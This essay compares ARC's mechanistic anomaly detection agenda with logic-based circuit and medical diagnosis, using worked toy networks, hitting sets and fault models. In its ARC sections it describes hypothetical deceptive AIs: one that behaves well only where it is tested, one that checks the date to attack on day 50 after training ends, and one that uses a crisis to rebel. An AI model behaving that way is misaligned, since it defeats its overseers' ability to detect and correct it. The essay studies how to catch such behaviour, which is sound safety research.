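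A proof would be the strictest explanation of this kind, but ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove much about a large network. It instead uses a *heuristic explanation*, a chain of reasonable steps that leads to an estimate and can be overturned by a better argument. The usual step is to presume that two quantities are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. If they treat whether n is prime and whether n + 2 is prime as roughly independent, the known density of primes leads them to expect infinitely many pairs, which nobody has proved. The presumption of independence is like Reiter's default ¬AB(c) because both are conjectures held until something contradicts them.

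Not every good estimate counts as mechanistic. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer (2026) admits that ARC has no clear definition of the word, but his working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, good performance on 100 random inputs is not enough to conclude that a network does well on average, because a deceptive network might behave well on exactly the inputs people test.

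The simplest candidate for a heuristic explanation is *cumulant propagation*. Cumulants are statistics that summarise a distribution: the mean, the variance, the covariances between pairs of quantities, and terms that involve three or more quantities. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate those of the first layer, then those of the second, and so on to the output.

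A toy network, not one of ARC's, illustrates the steps. Its inputs x and y are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes u = x + y and v = x + 2y, and the output is f = u × v. Both u and v have mean 0, so if we presume they are independent, our estimate for the mean of f is 0. But u and v depend on the same inputs, and their covariance is 1 + 2 = 3. Including this covariance raises the estimate to 3, which is exact.

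The same calculation splits any particular output into parts. Multiplying out gives f = x² + 3xy + 2y², so the deviation from the mean is

f − 3 = (x² − 1) + 3xy + 2(y² − 1).

The three terms are uncorrelated and have variances 2, 9 and 8, so the first accounts for only about 11% of the variance. At the input x = 3, y = 0, the output is 9 and the deviation is 6, made up of 8 from the first term, 0 from the second and −2 from the third. The other two terms account for 89% of the variance, but at this input they give a deviation of −2 instead of 6, because the output here depends on a mechanism that usually matters little. Terms such as x² − 1 are Wick products, and Christiano credits Wick products and cumulant propagation with giving ARC a clearer idea of how to attribute an effect to one part of an explanation.

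The calculation in the toy example is exact because it involves only sums and one product. Most networks contain other nonlinear steps, so propagating a limited set of cumulants gives an approximation. According to Winer, adding more cumulants improves the estimate for most settings of the weights.

A rival candidate is *causal scrubbing*, developed by Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. A researcher states a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what they compute. The test then swaps in activations (the values inside the network) from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies the swap should make no difference. The hypothesis explains the behaviour to the extent that the behaviour survives these swaps. A detector could take a hypothesis that passes this test on D and flag any input on which the swaps destroy the behaviour. ARC expected the two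 approaches to run into similar difficulties. But causal scrubbing gets its score by running the network on a sample of inputs, and this difference matters for Winer's rule.

### The detection rule

ARC first states its rule for an idealised case. Suppose the behaviour can come about through N mechanisms that never overlap, and mechanism k produces a share pₖ of the behaviour's occurrences on D, so the shares add up to 1. A few of the mechanisms may be bad, because even a carefully collected trusted set could contain cases that nobody noticed. The developers don't know which mechanisms are bad, and believe only that the bad ones together have a share of at most a small number ε.

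ARC calls a set of mechanisms *plausibly good* if its shares of the behaviour add up to at least 1 − ε. (The post introduces ε as a probability but then uses it as a share of the behaviour, which is what the rule requires. The two are equal only if the behaviour always occurs.) The complete set of good mechanisms leaves out at most ε, so it must be plausibly good. Therefore, if every plausibly good set covers the new case, the good mechanisms cover it too. The rule treats the case as abnormal if any plausibly good set fails to cover it.

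When mechanisms never overlap, the largest set that omits mechanism k has a share of 1 − pₖ, which is at least 1 − ε exactly when pₖ ≤ ε. The rule therefore flags a case if the mechanism that produced it has a share of ε or less.

| Mechanism behind the new case | Share on D | Share of the other three | Flag at ε = 0.001? | Flag at ε = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | no | no |
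| 3 | 0.0995 | 0.9005 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | yes | yes |

At ε = 0.001, a plausibly good set must have a share of at least 0.999, which is possible without mechanism 4 but not without mechanism 3. At ε = 0.1, the minimum share is only 0.9, so mechanism 3 is no longer required either. If mechanism 3 is harmless, the larger ε raises a false alarm on almost one ordinary case in ten. But at ε = 0.0001, the rule flags none of the four, so it misses mechanism 4 if that is the bad one. A mechanism that never operated on D has a share of 0, so the rule flags it at any ε.

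For real networks, ARC replaces sets of mechanisms with sub-explanations. A sub-explanation keeps only some of the mechanisms in the full heuristic explanation, and it is plausibly good if it still accounts for 1 − ε of the behaviour on D. For a new input, the rule takes the smallest amount of the behaviour that any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. (In his three-step summary in the comments, Christiano reverses the last step and flags the input when nobody can find a sub-explanation that fails.) Christiano adds that finding the explanation and the sub-explanation are both problems in NP, so a program can check a proposed answer quickly even if finding one is hard.

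ARC acknowledges that the rule can raise false alarms on ordinary inputs. If a billion harmless mechanisms contribute equally and ε is one in a billion, the rule does not distinguish any one of them from a bad mechanism. ARC considers this problem mild and suggests making ε smaller or having the AI choose plans whose mechanisms follow the usual mix.

Xu is also relaxed about inputs from the same distribution as D. He told Filan that a detector with a million trusted examples could flag every mechanism absent from those examples and still raise a false alarm on only about one in a million inputs. More examples would lower the rate further. This bound does not apply to inputs from a different distribution, and most of the objections concern those inputs.

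### The rule as a search for hitting sets

The following comparison with diagnosis is a reconstruction and does not come from ARC. A *support* for the behaviour on x* is a set of mechanisms that is enough to produce it, with no smaller subset that is also enough. Any support left intact still explains the behaviour, so to leave it unexplained we have to remove at least one mechanism from every support. The removed mechanisms form a hitting set for the supports. The rule flags x* if we can remove some hitting set and lose at most a share ε of the behaviour on D.

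Diagnosis has the same structure as ARC's rule. A conflict is in effect a support for a contradiction, and diagnosis retracts assumptions until the contradiction has no support left. ARC's rule removes mechanisms to see whether the behaviour can lose its support.

GDE's environments already serve as supports for ordinary conclusions. For example, {A1, M2} and {A1, A2, M3} each support X = 4, so to withdraw it, GDE would have to drop either A1 or both M2 and one of A2 and M3.

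This structure is not visible in the idealised case because each occurrence has only one support, with one member. Suppose instead that the four mechanisms never overlapped on D but can combine on a new input.

| How the new input gets the behaviour | Supports | Cheapest hitting set | Cost on D | Flag at ε = 0.001? | Flag at ε = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism 2 alone | {2} | {2} | 0.30 | no | no |
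| Mechanism 3 or 4, either being enough | {3}, {4} | {3, 4} | 0.10 | no | yes |
| Mechanisms 1 and 4 together | {1, 4} | {4} | 0.0005 | yes | yes |

In the second row, the rare mechanism 4 is active, but mechanism 3 would have produced the behaviour without it, so the smaller ε does not flag the input. In the third row, the very common mechanism 1 is not enough to explain the behaviour, which also needs mechanism 4.

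Reiter's search accepts any minimal hitting set, however improbable, and the diagnostician wants to know its members. ARC's rule can stop once it establishes whether some hitting set has a total weight of at most ε. Removing every mechanism always works, so a hitting set always exists and the result depends on the weight. When the weights of individual mechanisms add up, this is a weighted version of the NP-hard search for a smallest hitting set.

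The correspondence also requires that adding a mechanism never removes a behaviour, just as adding an assumption in logic never removes a contradiction. This can fail in a network because mechanisms can work against each other. In the toy network at x = 3, y = 0, the first term alone gives a deviation of 8, and adding the third lowers it to 6. If the behaviour of interest were a deviation above 7, the first term would produce it alone but not together with the third, so a search over supports would give wrong answers.

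### Explanations that can be cut anywhere

The rule depends on which sub-explanations it allows. Suppose a sub-explanation could be any list of inputs to accept. One list could contain x* and almost all of D, and it would accept x* whatever the network had done. Another could contain all of D and every other input except x*. ARC's rule flags an input when any plausibly good sub-explanation fails to cover it, and a list like the second exists for every new input, so the rule would flag them all. ARC recognises that unrestricted choice would ruin the method, though it mentions only the danger of accepting too much. It says that choosing a sub-explanation has to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can pick out individual cases.

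The toy network meets this requirement because each of its three terms affects nearly every input. Nobody has shown how to guarantee the same for the explanation of a large network.

Ramana Kumar raised a different worry in the comments on ARC's post. A mechanistic explanation describes the network's internal workings, and the network's concepts may not match ours. Whatever the network uses in place of our idea that objects persist might work well on the trusted set and fail on a new input, while the explanation in terms of its circuits still held. Christiano replied that an explanation covering both cases does no harm as long as another covers the trusted cases and not the new one. He didn't think Kumar's scenario was possible, and he asked for a concrete example of what would be happening in the world and in the network. Kumar responded that the approach looked unfalsifiable, because a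 counterexample would need a network that knows something is wrong while the usual explanation for its prediction still applies, and he thought those conditions contradicted each other. Neither of them could settle the matter without a definition of "explanation".

### Harmless novelty

A more practical problem is that useful actions are often new. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth and we want the AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it. We also want a warning if the AI uses the distraction to start a rebellion. Neither the deflection nor the rebellion happened in training. Vaniver, another commenter, made the same point about a new cancer drug, which can't cure patients "for the normal reason" when no earlier drug has cured them.

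Christiano answers that only part of the causal chain has to be normal. The patient should look healthy on camera for the usual reason, which is that they are healthy, but they may have become healthy in any way. Anomaly detection would then apply only to the link between the state of the world and the measurement. ARC's idea for isolating that link relies on comparing several sensors, and Christiano was less confident in this idea than in the choice of research problem.

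David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that anyone can draw the boundary between normal and anomalous inputs in the right place. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025), he imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that defeats them with its own, and asks whether the AI succeeded for the usual reason. He expects that a detector built from examples would raise false alarms constantly, even over a new type of drill. His colleagues expected false alarms only for more outlandish events. Matolcsi adds that this may not be a real disagreement, since nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

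He also argues that widening the definition of "usual" creates the opposite problem. An AI that behaves well only because this helps it gain power in the long term might one day turn on its developers for the same reason.

Christiano gave a partial answer to this in 2022. Suppose the AI always considers whether to tell the truth or betray its developers, and on D it always decides to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace that decision with the constant answer "tell the truth" and still account for everything on D. When the AI decides to lie, this sub-explanation no longer covers its behaviour, so the rule flags the case. Xu gave Filan a similar example, in which training ends on day 40 and the AI checks the date and plans to attack on day 50. Any explanation of its good behaviour has to include the claim that the check always gives the same result, which is false on day 50.

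This answer makes Matolcsi's first problem worse, because many harmless facts are also constant in training. Xu gives the example of a system that has only seen dates before 2024 and then encounters one in 2024. A rule that flags every departure from a training constant would flag that date as well as the betrayal.

ARC has studied a special case in which an anomaly is clearly defined. It assumes a slow model T that people trust, and a fast model U that was trained to give the same answers but might be deceptive. An anomaly is any input on which U gives a different answer than T would, and the detector has to flag it without taking the time to run T. Matolcsi calls this problem strictly easier than the general one but still doesn't see how T would help. Suppose T plays chess by searching every possible continuation and U is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but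 he can't imagine matching U's activations to parts of an exhaustive search.

### Whether anyone can find the explanations

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into defining explanations formally, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether a given explanation accounts for a particular case. ARC had some intuition for why the definition and the check should be possible, but no simple reason to think that finding explanations was tractable, and it named this as the likely main technical risk. ARC also argues that finding explanations is a fairly modest goal for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, so the whole field has a problem if it is intractable. That may be right, but it is not a reason to expect that explanations can be found.

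Matolcsi's main objection concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives the example of the language model GPT-2 continuing "Barack" with "Obama". The two words appeared together in the training data, and the weights contain no further explanation. An explanation has to take such regularities as given. But if the explanation can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to, it explains nothing that matters for safety.

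According to Matolcsi, ARC hoped to avoid drawing a line between the two. A search with a fixed computing budget would build the explanation piece by piece, guided by a score that rewarded explaining what was important. He thought the budget could easily go to the wrong things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any connection between these facts. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned, and never reach the deception.

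ARC has since changed its position. In a 2026 reply under the same post, an ARC researcher writes that everything about a pure computation should have an explanation. ARC was once prepared to treat the value of a queen to a chess-playing network as a brute fact, but now expects to derive it. ARC would take only facts about the input data from observation, and it prefers simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model. The explanation could be roughly as large as the network, and a larger computing budget would handle any detail that has no structure to explain.

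This reply makes it much clearer what an explanation may take for granted. It doesn't provide a way to find an explanation, and the researcher concedes that the changes make the agenda look "a lot more ambitious" and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

Studying a network's finished weights may not be enough. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

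### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into solving mechanistic anomaly detection on the assumption that heuristic explanations were available. By 2026 the technique had become a minor part of ARC's work. Winer's overview lists it fifth among the five ingredients of ARC's plan and labels it "Optional". He says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, that he can't begin to say how it would work, and that he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can explain it either. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but it is mostly a low priority.

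Matolcsi had made a similar point a year earlier, writing that the lack of any picture of the algorithms worried him more than any particular obstacle. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its work. An ARC researcher who replied to him in 2025 listed false alarms in anomaly detection among the biggest objections. The researcher saw anomaly detection as a test case for heuristic explanations, which would probably be useful for something even if this application failed.

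ARC now focuses on estimating how often a network will behave in a particular way, especially a catastrophic one, without waiting to observe it. Its central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any network architecture, some mechanistic method can estimate average behaviour at least as well, on average over random weights, as running the network on random samples. Winer reports a cumulant-propagation algorithm that does better than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. ARC has launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms.

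These results are for networks with random weights. A trained network has structure, which ARC plans to pass to the estimator as advice. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour through gradient descent in training, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, ARC may well know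 within 6 to 12 months. He still believes that explanations could help developers train a network according to the causes of its good behaviour, as the 2022 post had suggested. He says ARC has spent little time on this recently because the bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

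## What it takes for a behaviour to be explained

ARC's plan requires a way to tell whether an explanation accounts for a particular output. Diagnosis researchers faced a similar question in the late 1980s, when they disagreed about what makes a set of suspected faults a diagnosis. Reiter's theory requires only that the suspected faults be compatible with the observations, while the rival view requires that the observations follow from them.

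### Permitting an output and implying it

Let H be a hypothesis that gives the state of every component, for example that M1 is abnormal and the other four are normal. We also need to separate the inputs, which the experimenter chooses, from the outputs. Consistency-based diagnosis requires that

SD ∪ INPUTS ∪ H ∪ OUTPUTS is consistent.

Abductive diagnosis requires that

SD ∪ INPUTS ∪ H is consistent and entails OUTPUTS.

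"Entails" means that the outputs must be as observed in every situation where the description, inputs and hypothesis are all true. The abductive standard must also require consistency, because contradictory sentences entail everything. Both standards usually come with a preference for minimal hypotheses.

In *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis*, Poole distinguishes abduction from consistency-based diagnosis partly by the direction of entailment. In abduction the diagnosis entails the observations, while in consistency-based diagnosis the observations entail that at least one of the diagnoses is true. He also explains why inputs need separate treatment. If an experimenter enters 4 into a device and it outputs 16, only the 16 needs explaining, because the experimenter chose the 4.

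The diagnosis {M1} for the multiplier-adder device assumes that M2, M3 and A2 are normal. Then Y = 6, Z = 6 and G = 12, so the diagnosis entails the correct output. But the description doesn't constrain the output of an abnormal multiplier, so X could be any number, and so could F = X + 6. The diagnosis therefore permits the observed F = 10 but does not imply it.

Reiter's definition of prediction includes the observations among the premises, so every diagnosis trivially predicts every observation. On this definition {M1} also predicts X = 4, but that value comes from working backward from F = 10, so it can't explain F = 10.

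To derive F = 10, we have to add an assumption about how M1 fails. The input A = 3 is 11 in binary. If its last bit is stuck at 0, M1 receives 2 instead of 3 and outputs 2 × 2 = 4, so F = 4 + 6 = 10.

Entailment alone is still a weak test of an explanation. Finin and Morris (1988), in *Abductive Reasoning in Multiple Fault Diagnosis*, describe abduction as running a rule in reverse. If all P are Q, and this is Q, then perhaps it is P. They insist that the rule must express a cause. A car-repair program might contain the rule that engine knock implies bad timing, because knock is a good sign of bad timing, but knock does not explain it. They also point out that "A and B" always entails A, so any observation follows from the conjunction of itself with 2 + 2 = 4, even though that conjunction does not explain the observation.

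The hypothesis "M1 is broken and outputs 4" is not much better. It entails F = 10, but we chose 4 only because F was 10. The stuck-bit hypothesis is more informative because it also predicts M1's output for other inputs. With A = 5 and C = 2, for instance, M1 would output 8 instead of 10.

### Covering a patient's findings

Medical knowledge is largely about diseases and what they cause, which suits the abductive standard. Reggia, Nau and Wang's set-covering model, which Reiter discusses at length, uses four sets: the possible disorders, the possible findings, the pairs in which a disorder can cause a finding, and the findings the patient has. A *cover* is a set of disorders that includes at least one possible cause of each of the patient's findings.

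Here is an invented example.

| Disorder | Findings it can cause |
|---|---|
| Measles | fever, cough, rash |
| Influenza | fever, cough, muscle aches |
| Drug allergy | rash |
| Common cold | cough, runny nose |

Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and a rash. Measles alone covers all three findings, and so does influenza together with a drug allergy. Any other cover contains one of these two. Reggia and his colleagues originally accepted only the covers with the fewest disorders, which here means measles. Reiter argued for keeping every minimal cover, including influenza with a drug allergy, and he reports that Reggia's group had independently reached the same view.

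Influenza can cause a fever but doesn't always, so strictly speaking it doesn't entail one. Poole handles this by making the uncertain link a separate assumption, that on this occasion the patient's influenza has produced a fever. The set-covering model also takes no account of missing findings, so influenza stays on the list even though our patient has no muscle aches. Lucas (1998), who regards set covering as a specific theory of abductive diagnosis, adds that the original model can't represent several causes that together mask a finding.

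Reiter showed that his own theory could reproduce the model. The disorders take the place of components, and the default assumption is that each disorder is absent. For every finding the description contains a sentence that lists its possible causes, such as

OBSERVED(rash) → PRESENT(measles) ∨ PRESENT(drug allergy).

Once the doctor sees a rash, measles and drug allergy can't both be absent, so {measles, drug allergy} is a conflict. The fever gives the conflict {measles, influenza}, and the cough gives {measles, influenza, common cold}. The minimal hitting sets are {measles} and {influenza, drug allergy}, which are also the minimal covers. By Reiter's Theorem 7.1, the minimal hitting sets and the minimal covers are always the same.

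A consistency test can therefore replace an abductive one, at least here. But it relies on an implication from the finding to its possible causes, which is true only if the list of causes is complete. If the patient's rash comes from a plant that nobody listed, the description is false.

### A range of standards between the two

Console and Torasso (1991), in *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis*, showed that consistency and entailment are the two ends of a range. Theseider Dupré restates their definition in *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*. Under this definition, a diagnosis must entail every output in a chosen subset OBS⁺ and must not contradict the remaining outputs. If OBS⁺ is empty, this is consistency-based diagnosis, and if OBS⁺ contains all the outputs, it is abductive diagnosis. Moving an output into OBS⁺ can rule out diagnoses but cannot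 add any.

He also states the two conditions in terms of sets of values. Suppose a hypothesis predicts that some quantity lies in the set S, and the observation places it in the set O. The prediction is consistent with the observation if S and O overlap, and it implies the observation if S lies wholly inside O. For the multiplier-adder device, the inputs and the description of normal behaviour give these predictions.

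| Diagnosis | Possible values of F | Possible values of G |
|---|---|---|
| {M1} | any | 12 |
| {A1} | any | 12 |
| {M2, M3} | any | any |
| {M2, A2} | any | any |

All four diagnoses are consistent with F = 10 and G = 12. If we require a diagnosis to entail G = 12, only {M1} and {A1} remain. This requirement rules out the two pairs because each gives G = 12 only if its two faults cancel at G, which the hypothesis doesn't guarantee.

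If we require F = 10 as well, no diagnosis remains. This would happen for any device whose description covers only normal behaviour, because whatever follows from some components being normal also follows from all of them being normal. Such a description can therefore entail only the expected output. Console and Torasso (2006), in *Automated Diagnosis*, illustrate the limitation with an AND gate that receives 0 and 1 and outputs 1. A model of normal behaviour lets us conclude only that the gate is not working properly.

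Partial knowledge of faults can be worse than none under the abductive standard. Suppose we add M1's stuck bit to the description but know nothing about how the other components fail. Full abduction now returns M1 as the only diagnosis. This precision is misleading, because A1 could just as well be the broken part. Abduction leaves A1 out only because the description doesn't include a fault for it.

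### When the choice makes no difference

The two standards coincide if every hypothesis predicts an exact value for every output. In Theseider Dupré's proof, S then has only one member, so S either lies inside O or doesn't overlap it. Any prediction consistent with the observation therefore also implies it.

We can see this in the device by assigning a specific output to each broken part. Each of these four hypotheses then entails both readings: "M1 puts out 4", "A1 puts out 10", "M2 puts out 4 and M3 puts out 8", and "M2 puts out 4 and A2 puts out 12". Abduction therefore gives the same four sets of components as Reiter's theory.

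Fault knowledge is complete only if it includes all the effects of each fault and all the possible causes of each effect. Including all the effects makes the predictions exact, which guarantees that the two standards agree. But if a possible cause is missing, the true fault may not be among the hypotheses, and the two standards could then agree on the wrong answer.

Poole uses batteries as an example where even normal behaviour is imprecise. A normal battery has a voltage between 1.2 and 1.6 volts. A reading of 1.403 volts is consistent with a normal battery, but "the battery is normal" doesn't entail that reading. To meet the abductive standard, Poole adds the reading to the hypothesis, which becomes "the battery is normal and is producing 1.403 volts".

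Suppose next that two batteries in series read 1.456 volts together. If one of them is normal, the other must be between −0.144 and 0.256 volts, so it is abnormal. Consistency-based diagnosis needs nothing more to give two diagnoses, one for each battery. Abduction also needs a description of how broken batteries behave. Poole first writes only that their voltage falls outside the normal range, and then adds that a flat battery has between 0.3 and 1.2 volts and a shorted one has none. With those two faults, either one battery is shorted and the other is normal, or both are flat.

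A consistency-based program can reach the same conclusions, but only if its description includes the claim that every battery is normal, flat or shorted. This makes it awkward to extend. Poole imagines that someone has fitted a few undersized batteries, which produce between 0.5 and 0.8 volts. In the abductive version he adds one hypothesis and one rule. In the consistency-based version the existing rules have become false, because they classify any battery in that range as flat, so he has to rewrite them along with the list of faults. (A program that uses only normal behaviour needs no change, since it never said anything about why a voltage was low.)

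The best argument for consistency is that it needs no record of past failures, so the program never clears a component merely because its way of failing is unknown. Its weakness is that it accepts hypotheses that explain nothing. Theseider Dupré describes a tank that a pump fills while a control system regulates the outflow. When the pump weakens, the inflow drops and the control system reduces the outflow too. Whether the level keeps falling or starts to recover depends on which flow dropped more, and a qualitative model doesn't include that information. The hypothesis that the pump is weak is therefore consistent with anything the level does next, but doesn't imply any particular behaviour.

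His remedy is to add detail to the hypothesis. If the level recovers, the explanation is both that the pump is weak and that the outflow has dropped by more than the inflow, which means the control system is compensating. This seems to me the strongest argument for abduction, because a hypothesis that must entail the observed behaviour has to include the compensation as well as the fault.

Poole concludes that neither consistency nor entailment is the correct standard in general. He considers them equally powerful but says they require different knowledge, and he shows in *Representing Diagnosis Knowledge* how to write a causal problem for either one so that both give the same answers. Console and Torasso base the choice on how complete the model is. It makes sense to require entailment for an output if the model contains all of that output's possible causes, and to require only consistency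 if it doesn't.

### Where mechanistic anomaly detection belongs

ARC's test is much closer to entailment than to consistency, because it requires the usual mechanisms to produce the behaviour on the new input, not just to be compatible with it.

ARC's example is a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture usually stays the same because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. That account is consistent with the picture staying the same after a theft, but doesn't explain it, because the arrangement was not stable. ARC takes the same view of an atom-for-atom perfect replica. Diamonds normally stay in place because their atoms withstand small disturbances, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to leave everything looking the same.

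A pure consistency test would rarely raise an alarm, because a heuristic explanation is mostly about averages. If we leave the x² − 1 term out of the explanation of the toy network from the previous section, the remaining terms give a mean of 3 and a variance of 17. At x = 3, y = 0 the output is 9, which is an unremarkable one and a half standard deviations or so above the mean. Even an output of 900 would not strictly contradict a claim about a mean and a variance. The coverage test clearly shows that the output of 9 is unexplained, because the remaining terms contribute −2 to a deviation of 6.

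Some explanations, however, include a claim about every input, which a single input can contradict. For example, a consistency test would catch the AI in Mark Xu's example that plans to attack on day 50, because its date check gives a new result that day.

Unlike entailment, coverage comes in degrees, because a sub-explanation can account for part of the effect on a new input. ARC does not specify in its general rule how low coverage must be to trigger an alarm.

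In Console and Torasso's terms, x* is the input and f(x*) is the only member of OBS⁺, so none of the network's other outputs need an explanation. The choice of f therefore matters. If f records only whether the diamond appears on camera, the detector will ignore a strange prediction about the vault door.

ARC also applies its standard to the account of normal working, raising an alarm if that account fails, whereas abductive diagnosis tests hypotheses about faults and drops the ones that fail. An incomplete model can therefore cause diagnosis to eliminate the true fault, as with A1 above. In anomaly detection, it causes false alarms when something new but harmless happens, such as the AI foiling a robbery when the trusted cases contain no robberies. ARC considers this a much more severe problem than false alarms on ordinary inputs.

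### Correct outputs with the wrong causes

If an observation fits normal working, Reiter's method yields only the empty diagnosis, which names no faulty component (Proposition 3.2). Reiter thinks this is right, since there is no reason to suspect a component when nothing looks wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for such cases, for example when the diamond appears on camera as it should and we need to find out why.

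Poole illustrates the difficulty with a circuit of two inverters in series, each of which should turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The input is 1 and the output is 1. Both inverters may have worked, or both may have passed their input through unchanged. The only minimal diagnosis is the empty one, in which neither inverter is faulty.

Poole reads that diagnosis in two ways. If "normal" means working correctly at all times, which is how he understands de Kleer and Williams, one correct output proves very little and either inverter could still be broken. If "normal" means working correctly on this occasion, we can appeal to parsimony, as Reiter does, and conclude that both inverters worked, though Poole points out that this could be false. The circuit gives no cause for alarm on either reading.

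Switching to the abductive standard doesn't help. The normal account passes that test as well, because two working inverters entail an output of 1, but two inverters that pass their input through also entail it. ARC needs to know which mechanism operated on this input, and entailment can't distinguish between the two.

Measuring inside the device can reveal faults that its input and output hide. When two inverters in series receive a 1 and output a 1, the wire between them carries a 0 if both are sound. If it carries a 1, each inverter has turned a 1 into a 1, so both must be abnormal. Reiter's theory handles this without any change, because a measurement is another observation. A neural network ought to be an even better subject, since software can record every activation exactly.

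The reply is correct for circuits, but it depends on having an expected value (0 for the middle wire) to compare with the measurement. It is much less clear where the expected values for a network's activations would come from.

If the weights serve as the system description, every observation is consistent with it and the diagnosis is always empty. The network runs on those same weights, so as long as the hardware works, each recorded activation will match the one calculated from them, whether the network is being honest or deceptive.

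Alternatively, one could record the range of each activation on the trusted set and treat anything outside it as a contradiction. This is ordinary anomaly detection applied to the network's activations, and it would flag unusual inputs that the network handles in its usual way. It could also miss the cases that matter most, because a network that is honest in training could become deceptive later without any single activation leaving its usual range. ARC expects both behaviours to involve the same parts of the network, with the variation in the answers coming from the network's beliefs in training and from its strategy later.

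One of ARC's suggested test problems shows what is missing. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across this grid. Sensors watch the cells at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In the training data, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first does, a single glider has triggered both by travelling between them. In the new case, two separate gliders trigger the sensors 200 steps apart.

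Anyone who can read the grid could tell the two cases apart with an internal measurement. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a single glider would be near (50, 50) at step 100. ARC rules out this shortcut by supposing that the network learns the state of the whole grid in a form that people can't understand. All the readings are available, but nobody knows which of them corresponds to the midpoint or what it should be when one glider is on its way. ARC wants a heuristic explanation to supply that expected value. Without one, a consistency test has no prediction to compare with further measurements of the network.

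## Fault models and faults nobody anticipated

A description of normal behaviour is enough to detect a fault that nobody has seen before. The description of the multiplier-adder device gives M1's correct output for any inputs, so M1 becomes a suspect whenever that output contradicts the readings, whether the cause is a stuck bit, a cracked joint or an unknown fault. A description that covers only normal behaviour is a *weak fault model*. A *strong fault model* also describes how each component behaves under each of its known faults.

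Early diagnostic programs relied on lists of known failures. According to de Kleer and Williams in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989), these lists helped the programs narrow down the possible causes, but only if they included every possible failure. Otherwise, the programs gave wrong diagnoses, took useless measurements or stopped without a diagnosis. A weak fault model avoids this problem because it doesn't specify how faulty components behave, but for the same reason it can't distinguish likely faults from absurd ones. De Kleer and Williams note that most programs of this kind would treat a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to become permanently lit, even when disconnected.

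### Bulbs that shine without power

Struss and Dressler (1989) addressed this problem in *"Physical Negation"* with a circuit of bulbs and a battery. In their example, simplified here by leaving out the wires, a battery S powers three bulbs, B1, B2 and B3, connected in parallel. A normal battery supplies a voltage, and a normal bulb is lit exactly when it receives one. B1 and B2 are dark, and B3 is lit.

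If the battery S and bulb B1 were both normal, B1 would be lit. It is dark, so {S, B1} is a conflict, and so is {S, B2} for the same reason. If B3 is normal, its light means that there is a voltage, so a normal B1 or B2 would be lit too. This makes {B1, B3} and {B2, B3} conflicts. The minimal hitting sets are {B1, B2}, which means that two bulbs have burnt out, and {S, B3}, which means that the battery is dead and B3 is shining without power. Both contain two faults, so counting faults gives no reason to prefer the first diagnosis, which is the sensible one.

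Physical negation adds a statement of what a broken component can do. For bulbs, the rule is that a broken bulb is dark. B3 is lit, so it can't be broken, and it follows that B1 and B2 are broken. The only remaining diagnosis is {B1, B2}. Struss and Dressler built this reasoning into GDE+, an extension of GDE that can prove a component is working correctly. GDE+ also checks whether a suspected fault would explain the observations, which brings it closer to the abductive standard.

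The proof depends on the list of faults being complete. Suppose S were dead and someone had replaced B3 with a lamp that contains its own battery. The correct diagnosis would be {S, B3}, but a program with the rule about broken bulbs would conclude that B3 is working and that two good bulbs are broken.

Friedrich and colleagues, in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models*, propose a more modest addition. The builder states what can never happen, for example that a bulb is lit without a voltage, instead of listing how each component can fail. This removes {S, B3} but leaves open whether B3 has some other defect, such as being too dim. If the description is made up of Horn clauses (rules with at most one conclusion), a program can also find a first diagnosis in polynomial time, whereas fault models can require exponential time in the worst case. The lamp with its own battery would still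 defeat the axiom, because it lights without a voltage from the circuit.

Collins (1994) tried to keep the explanatory power of fault models without writing any. His thesis uses a general theory of physical processes to model the broken device, so a program could in principle explain a failure that nobody had listed in advance. This only works if the theory is broad enough to cover the failure.

### Sherlock and the unknown mode

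De Kleer and Williams extended GDE into a program called Sherlock, which uses knowledge of common faults without assuming that the list is complete. Sherlock gives each component a set of *behavioural modes* and assumes that it is in exactly one of them. An inverter has four:

- good (G), in which the output is the opposite of the input;
- stuck at 1 (S1), in which the output is always 1;
- stuck at 0 (S0), in which the output is always 0;
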